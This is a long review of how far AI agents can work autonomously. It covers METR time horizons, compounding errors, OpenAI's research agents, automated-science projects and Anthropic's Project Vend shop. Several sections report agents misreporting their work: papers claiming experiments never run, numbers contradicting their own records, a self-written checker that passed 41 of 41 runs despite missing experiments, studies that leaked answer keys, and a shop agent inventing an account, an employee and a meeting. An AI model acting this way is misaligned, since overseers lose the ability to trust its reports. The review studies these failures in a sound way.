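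METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months for 2019 to 2025 in the original study.

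The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's own estimate for GPT-5 also rose by 55% when it updated its tasks and switched testing software in January, although the model had not changed.

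A tenfold increase in time horizon also represents different amounts of progress depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used a more flexible curve than METR did to relate a task's difficulty to its length. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range that took people longer were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Modest improvements in the models probably explain some of the early growth in horizons, but not the later growth, which took place on the steeper part of the curve.

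### Why a long horizon is not independence

A 16-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 16-hour task might take one of them a few hours. An agent could also run for a month on work that a person could do in a morning.

METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. Agents can split a large proof project into separate lemmas, so the project's size is weak evidence of the underlying model's time horizon.

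METR supplies the goal and all the necessary context, and checks the result. The agent has to choose its own subgoals and work without human help until it finishes or runs out of time or tokens. The results are good evidence that models can work through a large, bounded task on their own once someone has assigned it. They don't show whether models can work without an assigned task, because the score doesn't depend on whether a model could have thought of the task itself.

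The tasks are also less messy than most jobs. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, since an experienced employee would already know the code and the people involved. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI actually do, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

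METR's November update included tasks where much of the difficulty was in judgment. Models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is closer to choosing a goal than anything in the January task set. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training may explain some of the gap, because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, and nobody has a program that can check whether researchers will learn anything from an evaluation.

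### Whether small errors add up

The calculation about errors in the Fermat proof also applies to other long tasks. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and cannot afford a single mistake, it completes a chain of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. The length at which it has even odds of finishing is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If steps fail independently and one failure ends the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. With 99.9% reliability per step, that rises to about 693 steps. At 99%, the chance of completing 1,000 steps would be less than one in 20,000.

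Horizons can grow quickly because, by the same formula, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the chain about ten times longer. If steps take equal time, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% extends a one-hour horizon to about ten hours. That improvement would barely show on a test of single steps, so people who see only those scores might think progress had stalled.

But the formula only holds if every error is fatal, and programmers routinely fix their errors after running the code and seeing it crash. Suppose that an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes before they do damage. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the even-odds length is back to about 693 steps, even though the agent makes mistakes as often as before. The agent has to notice an error to repair it. A crash is obvious immediately, while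 AutoGPT's false statement in a privacy policy produced no error message.

METR's results also suggest that failures on long tasks depend more on the particular task than on chance. METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes the model's estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts at one task would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. Which tasks the agent could do apparently had little to do with their length.

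#### Experiments with very long chains

Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested execution separately from planning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named some of the words at each turn. The model had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or decisions.

Accuracy on each step fell as the run went on, even for models that had started out almost perfect. To find out why, the researchers put more wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more mistakes on later turns. The independent-steps formula therefore overestimated how well these models would do, because one error made the next more likely. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason before answering did not. GPT-5, when allowed to reason, carried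 out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Adding numbers is far simpler than research, but the results show that the decline is not inevitable for language models.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) relied on the scaffold to correct errors. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 1,048,575 moves ($2^{20} - 1$). The researchers made a separate request for each move, giving the model the current position and the strategy. They repeated the request until one answer led the others by a fixed number of votes.

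Suppose that each vote is right 99% of the time and that there is only one possible wrong answer. If an answer needs a lead of $k$ votes to win, the wrong one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 99^k}.$$

For $k = 4$, the chance of a mistake on each move is about one in 96 million, so the chance of any mistake in a million moves is about 1%. Without voting, the same model would have about a 50% chance of getting past move 69 without a mistake. The researchers' system completed the puzzle without an error.

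Voting works here because people had already split the puzzle into steps with one right answer each, and the model usually got them right. On the tasks that the GPT-5 agent always failed, more votes would only confirm the wrong answer. Compounding errors are therefore a bigger obstacle on open-ended tasks, where somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake before a test or vote can detect one.

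### Fetching a key that opens nothing

An agent can carry out every step correctly and still pursue the wrong goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in a setting simple enough that they could calculate the best move at every point. They placed GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, in a grid drawn with text characters. The model could see the whole grid, including its own position, the walls and a goal square, and chose one move at a time.

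On some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to collect a key first, which is the simplest form of subgoal. The system prompt explained what the key and door were. The agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that were not the best available were toward the key. In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in about two-thirds of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key, but a difference that small over 100 pairs of runs could easily be chance.

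Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having, and that its instructions did not fully override this. The detour does little harm when the goal square is on the screen and somebody has told the agent to reach it. An agent that has to choose its own goals has no such instruction and may be more likely to pursue things merely because they look like goals, though the experiment did not test this.

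Many of the agent's bad moves probably happened because it had lost track of where things were, not because it was distracted from the goal. The researchers trained a small classifier to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. This evidence is indirect, because changing the activity in a single layer did not reliably change the agent's moves.

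We cannot infer from tests of a 20-billion-parameter model on a small grid how often the best current agents pursue useless subgoals. However, Arghal and colleagues found that even frontier models performed poorly when they could see only part of a grid, and often returned to places they had already visited. The researchers left those grids out of the main study because they could not distinguish a poor grasp of the goal from poor exploration.

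### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on what agents do inside its research organization, where the tasks are real and the agents work in a large existing codebase. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 6, 2026), the company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

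By mid-August, the organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that this is 24.8 hours of agent running time for every eight-hour day a person works, including time from agents that other agents started. Because the figure measures running time, a researcher who leaves three agents running in parallel all day gets close to it even if none of them produces anything useful. An agent that fails for five hours adds more to the total than one that succeeds in ten minutes.

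Better evidence of useful work comes from OpenAI's internal help channel, where researchers ask other teams for technical support. Daily posts have declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel staffed by people. One team has stopped holding sessions to help colleagues troubleshoot experiments. Researchers presumably would have kept asking colleagues for help if the agents' answers did not work.

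OpenAI followed up on November 18 with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents now complete, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That figure is an average, and agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a model after training. A time horizon gives each model a single number based on task length, but the OpenAI figures suggest that the type of task can matter as much as the length.

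The 46% also depends on what researchers choose to delegate. If they delegate only tasks that agents tend to be good at, the figure overstates what agents could do across the whole job. But if they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate could stay flat. In the September study, OpenAI used another AI agent to classify outcomes and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. That probably removed many of the most open-ended tasks, because success is hardest to judge on those.

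Agents that succeeded in September often had human help. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, whereas METR's agents had nobody to ask. An intervention might supply missing context, correct a mistake or tell the agent to continue, and the published figures do not separate these.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, using an Epoch AI classification that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. Counting tokens understates the importance of decisions, because a researcher can cancel a month of work in one sentence. Still, OpenAI states that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale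 up, pause or deploy systems.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that these internal figures undermine forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 12 minutes. Extrapolating to September from a broader index of AI capabilities gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times longer. The ratio falls to 33 when Naam compares estimates for the same models.

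Part of this gap may come from tasks that no agent could complete, an objection that Naam's post discusses. Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible, perhaps because a file no longer exists or the researcher described the wrong bug. The success rate then can't exceed 85%, even on very short tasks. In the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of eight hours on possible tasks and $b = 1$, the 80% horizon would fall from two hours to 30 minutes, though the model would be just as capable. METR removes broken and confusing tasks from its set, which makes its measurements more precise. People who give agents real work can't remove such tasks in advance, so the agent also has to find out when a request makes no sense and what the person needed instead.

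## Carrying out scientific research from idea to paper

When a researcher at OpenAI gives an agent a task, someone has already decided that the task is worth doing. A scientist starting a new project has to make that decision, then design and run experiments, interpret the results and persuade other scientists in a paper. Several groups have now had agents attempt the whole sequence. Their results are harder to score than a proof or a bug fix, because no program can check that an idea was worth having, and a paper can read well even if its experiments never took place.

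### The AI Scientist

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities. It does machine learning research, where experiments can usually run entirely on a computer. A user names a subfield, and the software prompts a language model to build up a collection of research ideas, each with a hypothesis, a reason it is interesting and a plan for testing it. The software then searches a database of published papers and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.

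The system has two modes, which differ mainly in how much people give it to start from:

| Stage | Template mode | Open-ended mode |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Variations on a simple experiment that people supply as working code | A proposal like the abstract of a paper, with no starting code |
| Code | Edits to the supplied code | Written from scratch |
| Experiments | Up to five, one after another, with up to four attempts to repair each one that crashes | Many versions in parallel, over four stages |
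| Paper | Filled in section by section from the model's notes | Drafted by a reasoning model, then revised |
| Self-review | Five automatic reviews, merged into one decision | The same |

In open-ended mode, the experiments form a tree. A model writes a plan and the code for it, and the software runs the code. If the code crashes, or if a second model finds the resulting graphs misleading, the software marks that version as buggy. It then picks several versions to extend, choosing sometimes a buggy version to repair and otherwise the working version that a model ranks as most promising. The first stage produces a working prototype, the second tunes its settings, the third runs the main experiments, and the fourth removes one component at a time to see what each contributed.

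The developers fixed the order of these stages and the rule for ending each one. The AI Scientist is therefore partly a workflow, under the distinction Anthropic's engineers draw between workflows and agents. The model chooses the question and writes the code, but it doesn't have to work out that a prototype comes before a full experiment, or decide when to stop and write up the results.

#### How the system judges its own papers

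The automatic reviewer follows the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Yamada and colleagues compared its decisions on human papers with those of a real conference. Let $a$ be the share of accepted papers that it wrongly rejects, and $b$ the share of rejected papers that it wrongly accepts. Balanced accuracy averages its success on the two groups:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1 - a) + (1 - b)}{2}$$

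On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, $a$ was 17% and $b$ was 52%, for a balanced accuracy of about 66%. People have about the same balanced accuracy. In a 2021 experiment, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. When one committee's decisions were compared with the other's, $a$ was 52% and $b$ was 17%.

The two scores match, but the reviewers make opposite mistakes. Human reviewers reject about half the papers that their colleagues would accept, while the automatic reviewer accepts about half the papers that people rejected. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different conferences. Accepting bad papers is the worse mistake for a system that judges its own work.

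#### The workshop paper

To get an outside opinion, the researchers submitted three papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, another leading conference, with the organizers' prior agreement. They gave the open-ended mode no direction beyond the workshop's broad theme, the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed to improve it. People picked the most promising outputs at every stage and chose the three finished papers, checking that each fit the theme, had the right format and came with code that ran and implemented the idea. They did not edit the papers.

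Three of the 43 submissions to a workshop came from AI. Reviewers knew that some submissions did, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organizers said it would very likely have been accepted. The team withdrew it, as they had planned from the start. The other two did not meet the standard for acceptance.

Passing peer review was less impressive here than it sounds, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. The workshop would have accepted about two of any three typical submissions. Yamada and colleagues judged none of the three papers they submitted good enough for the main conference.

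Human selection also matters, because an independent scientist has to find its good papers alone. Yamada and colleagues rightly point out that without this selection the system would have written the same three papers, along with others and at greater cost. Somebody would then have had to find the good paper among them.

The models in the system date from 2025 or earlier, and papers by newer models scored higher with the automatic reviewer. Another early attempt, described in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had a similar success rate. Six agents built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code tried four research ideas, one of which led to a published paper. The agents' recurring faults included weak scientific taste and declaring success despite obvious failures.

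### Following a scientist's direction

A bad paper from The AI Scientist could mean that the idea was poor, that the system carried out a good idea badly, or both. *Into the Unknown* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes by having scientists supply the ideas. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, suggested follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in fields from plasma physics to computational chemistry. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, and they believed each would merit publication if done well.

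Each scientist described the research direction in two or three sentences and explained what a successful paper would have to establish. Claude Opus 5 expanded this into a detailed assignment and a checklist, which the scientists corrected line by line, making 112 edits. One draft, about choosing X-ray measurements efficiently, required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version defined the best outcome as matching the older methods' final accuracy on at least four of the five functions, with no more than half the measurements.

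The agents could read all the conditions. They had the original paper with its code and data, internet access, powerful computers and no time limit. In early trials they often stopped before finishing, so software relaunched each agent, for up to five rounds, until the agent judged its own submission complete. People therefore supplied the goal and most of the context, and software prompted the agents to continue. About half the directions still left the agent with a real decision. For example, an agent assigned to find out where a method fails has no score to maximize and has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

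Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. An automatic judge checked whether the work was honest, complete and up to the scientist's standard. None of the 135 passed all three checks, and 114 failed on honesty alone.

| Agent | Papers with no integrity failure | Integrity conditions met | Scientists' other conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 98% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 89% | 75% |
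| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90% | 80% |
| The other six | 0 of 90 | 54% to 67% | 44% to 71% |

The zero is partly due to strict grading. A paper had to meet every condition, and an agent with an independent 84% chance of meeting each one would meet all 30 on a list about once in 200 attempts. Nobody has given human papers the same test. 128 papers lost marks for missing files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, which few journals would require.

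Even if meeting 90% of the conditions for scientific success is enough, GPT-6 Astra succeeds on only four of its 15 papers. The agents' integrity failures were also serious. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the numbers contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done. AutoGPT's imaginary test readers in 2023 were a failure of this last kind. GPT-6 Astra claimed work it had not done in just one of its papers, so this problem, at least, seems to be shrinking quickly.

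#### A paper with four missing experiments

Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of a mathematical function called a kernel, each at two settings, but the program it wrote to launch the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had run, but based it on the launcher's list instead of the original plan. The checker therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Claude Fable 5 kept relying on the checker in later reviews.

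Each program worked as written. The error was in copying the list, and a check that uses the same source as the work can't find what that source left out. Kim and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found this kind of leniency in 58, where the agent treated a narrow check as proof that it had met a broad requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

In 34 of the 64, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, found that its method missed the target for learning from little data and did worse than the existing method on all three additional materials. After substantial attempts to improve the method, it wrote the paper around these results instead of trying a different approach. Reporting a failure openly is good science, but the agent had no deadline and chose to give up.

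More time alone did not help. The papers each agent spent the longest on did not meet a larger share of the conditions than its other papers.

### Planning experiments that take half a year

The experiments in *Into the Unknown* ran as code, so an agent that noticed a mistake could rerun them, which a biologist growing a crop can't do. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) used a simulated greenhouse with four compartments to test how agents plan when each experiment is slow and irreversible.

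The agent has one year to find a good climate policy for a site whose crop variety, equipment and prices it can't see. A policy sets six things, including day and night temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of artificial light. Each crop takes 180 days, plus two for cleaning. The agent can stop a crop early, but then loses it. At the end it recommends one policy, and a hidden program calculates the profit that policy would make in three years of weather the agent has never seen.

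Three language models ran this year on 48 sites. Ding and Feng compared them with a numerical optimizer, a conventional program that fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the next trial. The scores are in euros per square meter:

| Method | Policy before any experiments | Policy after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical optimizer | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
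| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

The optimizer started from a standard grower's setting, which the language models did not have. After a year of experiments, the models had learned roughly what a grower could have told them at the start.

In at least 94% of the campaigns where they could read sensors during the season, the models planted nothing new until their first crops had finished, so the readings could not affect what they planted next. This may have been a reasonable choice, although Ding and Feng count it as a weakness. No crop can start after day 183, so a compartment left empty until mid-season grows one crop that year instead of two. The optimizer did stagger its planting, but it gained nothing from the readings either.

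When Ding and Feng gave the evidence from one campaign to the other methods, none made significantly better recommendations from it, so the models did not go wrong in the final step either. The more likely causes are where the models started and which policies they chose to try.

All three were low-cost models, and running one through a year twice cost less than ten cents. Stronger models might do much better. The optimizer also had much more context, because Ding and Feng had tuned it on other simulated sites. In a pilot, a plain optimizer without that preparation ended 7.30 euros below the grower's setting. The gap in the table therefore depends heavily on background knowledge. Changing one assumption about heat loss through the side walls also erased the gap for MiMo. The test suggests that a year of slow experiments can't easily make up for missing context. It is weaker evidence that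 language models are bad at planning.

### A research community of 936 agents

Scientists usually rely on colleagues and referees, as well as their own checks, to find mistakes. In *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint released in November, Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues tested whether agents could find each other's mistakes. Maier (2026) describes the work in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 35 laboratories run by people operated 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models.

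People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents posted studies on a shared server and talked in a shared chat workspace, where they created 229 rooms and exchanged about 9,500 messages. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. A record like this would have exposed many of the bad papers in *Into the Unknown*.

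The agents showed some good habits that nobody had imposed. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 publicly corrected their own claims before the study came out, often within hours. Only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis, which suggests that the agents were not simply claiming success.

In the last week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. When the reviewers stopped because their credit had run out, the agent serving as editor instead read the code behind three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one study, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

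Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own study, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the study. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant.

#### Reading a paper and running its code

The journal's ordinary referees read only the text, and they were much less useful. Given 16 drafts with a known flaw, they caught it in 11. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrections openly mentioned the limitation. By the formula for balanced accuracy, that is

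$$\frac{\tfrac{11}{16} + \tfrac{6}{16}}{2} \approx 53\%,$$

when guessing would score 50%. The sample is small, but a referee who objects almost as often to the sound version as to the broken one is not telling the author much.

Testing the referees' criticisms with code made them far more informative. A guest editor turned 276 of the criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' own data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The criticisms were therefore worth following up, but nobody could tell which were right until a program had tested them. Such tests give agents a much weaker version of the advantage that Lean gives them in mathematics.

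The agents were also poor at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts reporting no significant effect, 68% wrongly presented this as proof that no effect existed, even though a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. At one point agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Checking the numbers against the files would not catch this, because the numbers were all recorded correctly.

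### Judging whether an idea is any good

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research in the experiment was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. The evidence comes from two comparisons, one much stronger than the other.

In the weaker comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 similar human preprints without knowing who had written them. The agents scored about two points higher out of ten for rigor, and people scored 0.39 points higher for novelty. Both differences may be unreliable because the Gemini models read only the text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups that the researchers tested in the same experiment failed a simple check using text with scrambled words. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process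 for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories were not significantly different from the human ones.

The other comparison looked at the content of papers on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. This was the agents' most popular subject. Of 166 human papers from major conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. A fix that beat the best existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies only diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves.

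That gap is too large to dismiss, but it probably overstates the difference between agents and people. Conferences reject most papers and favor new methods, so the human papers had already been selected for novelty. A fairer comparison would include rejected papers. The agents also got as much credit for a negative result as for a positive one, which gave them less reason to keep working until they had a fix.

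Adding more agents did not solve the problem. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on whichever approach was ahead early and explored less. Many of the agents also ran on the same models, so they tended to have the same blind spots.

*Into the Unknown* shows how hard it is to automate this kind of judgment. Kim and colleagues asked scientists to assess some of the agents' papers and compared their comments with the automatic judge's. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' verdicts on whether a paper had achieved what its assignment required. But the checklist covered only about 75% of their criticisms of scientific quality and impact, and the judge agreed with only 64% of the criticisms it covered.

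In one case, a scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier methods without explaining how they had motivated the new one. The automatic judge had given it high marks on this point because the paper included comparisons with earlier methods.

An idea can also look better before anyone tries it. Kim and colleagues cite research by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, who found that ideas from language models seemed novel at first but lost most of that advantage once people carried them out. The AI Scientist picks its ideas before running any experiments, so it chooses them when they are hardest to judge.

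Agents that choose their own directions do better when a program can check the result. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents that worked toward a shared research goal with no coordinator and no fixed sequence of steps. They found new results on five problems, including how many spheres can touch another sphere of the same size. The answer is six in two dimensions. In 11 dimensions, the agents found new arrangements of 604 spheres.

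Finding such an arrangement takes a lot of ingenuity, but a computer can verify it just by checking that none of the 182,106 pairs of spheres overlap. The agents could therefore try a strange idea and easily find out whether it worked. People had chosen the problems, though, so this is evidence that agents can pick a promising route to a goal they are given, but not that they can choose their own goals.

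### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

In biology, agents have produced at least one finding that specialists considered important enough to argue over. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced on September 23 that Claude had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted to edit genes. Anthropic wrote that Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists." Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that about 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours.

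Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. Mestre says he described the system in 2022 and had shared the data with Claude, as Martínez Ron reports in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus ideas* (2026). He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested.

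The Irish Times (2026) reports in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Anthropic denied having trained Claude on users' conversations and said its biology team could not read them. If that is true, the match with Mestre's work does not count against the agents. Two groups that search similar DNA databases for unusual systems may well find the same one, and scientists have often made the same discovery independently.

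Anthropic does not address Mestre's point about guidance in its reply. "High-level direction" could mean telling the agents to look for unfamiliar families of proteins, which is what Anthropic says its laboratory is for. It could also mean telling them to look for enzymes beside repeated stretches of DNA, in which case a biologist would already have done much of the work. Even in the first case, people chose the goal. The importance of the finding was also hard to judge, because nobody yet knew what the enzyme system did.

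Researchers could use the agents' instructions and logs to determine how much people contributed. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) did this with agents running real experiments at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. People set the objectives, and the researchers then audited the transcripts to see whether a person or an agent had made each decision.

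## Running a shop for weeks or months

Running a business is a convenient test for agents with few instructions because the bank balance is a fairly good measure of success. Research is harder to test this way, since no program can judge whether a scientific idea was worth having. People can state the goal of a business in a sentence, such as "make a profit", and leave the agent to decide what to sell, what to charge and what to do next. The job also has no natural end, because a shop has to keep making money from week to week.

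### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the system prompt, which included instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products and a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The staff called the agent Claudius.

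Claudius chose the stock, decided when to reorder and set the prices, which it could change at the checkout. It could also search the web, send emails and talk to customers on Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in the context window. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. Claudius's email tool could not reach the outside world, and the staff also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

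Claudius got ideas for the shop from its customers. One jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and started a run of orders for what Claudius called "specialty metal items". Another suggested taking pre-orders, so Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Claudius could respond to demand than that it could come up with a new line of business on its own.

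Claudius lost money, mostly through mistakes a new shop assistant would have avoided. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

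It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests, and adds that it lacked good tools for remembering customers and past decisions. The discounts fit both explanations. Claudius accepted the right reasoning once someone supplied it, but didn't stick to its decision.

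On March 31, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that the date was April 1 and making up a meeting in which security told it the episode was a prank. Anthropic does not know what caused this behavior.

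#### The second phase

Anthropic's December follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a much more successful business. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had a web browser, reminders, software for tracking customers, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. New instructions made it research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

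Two other agents also joined Claudius. Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, made a decent profit on many of its products. Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, so it provided little independent judgment.

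People still made the deliveries, approved every purchase and rescued the agents from bad deals. For instance, Claudius and Cash were both ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

### Newer models or better procedures

Project Vend cannot show how much of the improvement came from the newer models, because Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. Anthropic considers the required price and delivery checks among the most effective changes. Some of the other fixes didn't depend on a smarter model either. An agent that can see what a cube cost is less likely to sell it at a loss, and some cubes became much easier to sell at a profit after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. Employees had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for deals.

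A simulation can separate these causes by giving different models the same shop. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, February 2025) introduced a simulated vending machine business that agents ran over more than 20 million tokens. Each part of the job was easy, but every model had runs that went wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into "meltdown" loops about something irrelevant, and they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection to when the context window filled up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented them.

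Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives each agent $500 and one simulated year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock into the vending machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The system prompt explicitly states that the score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

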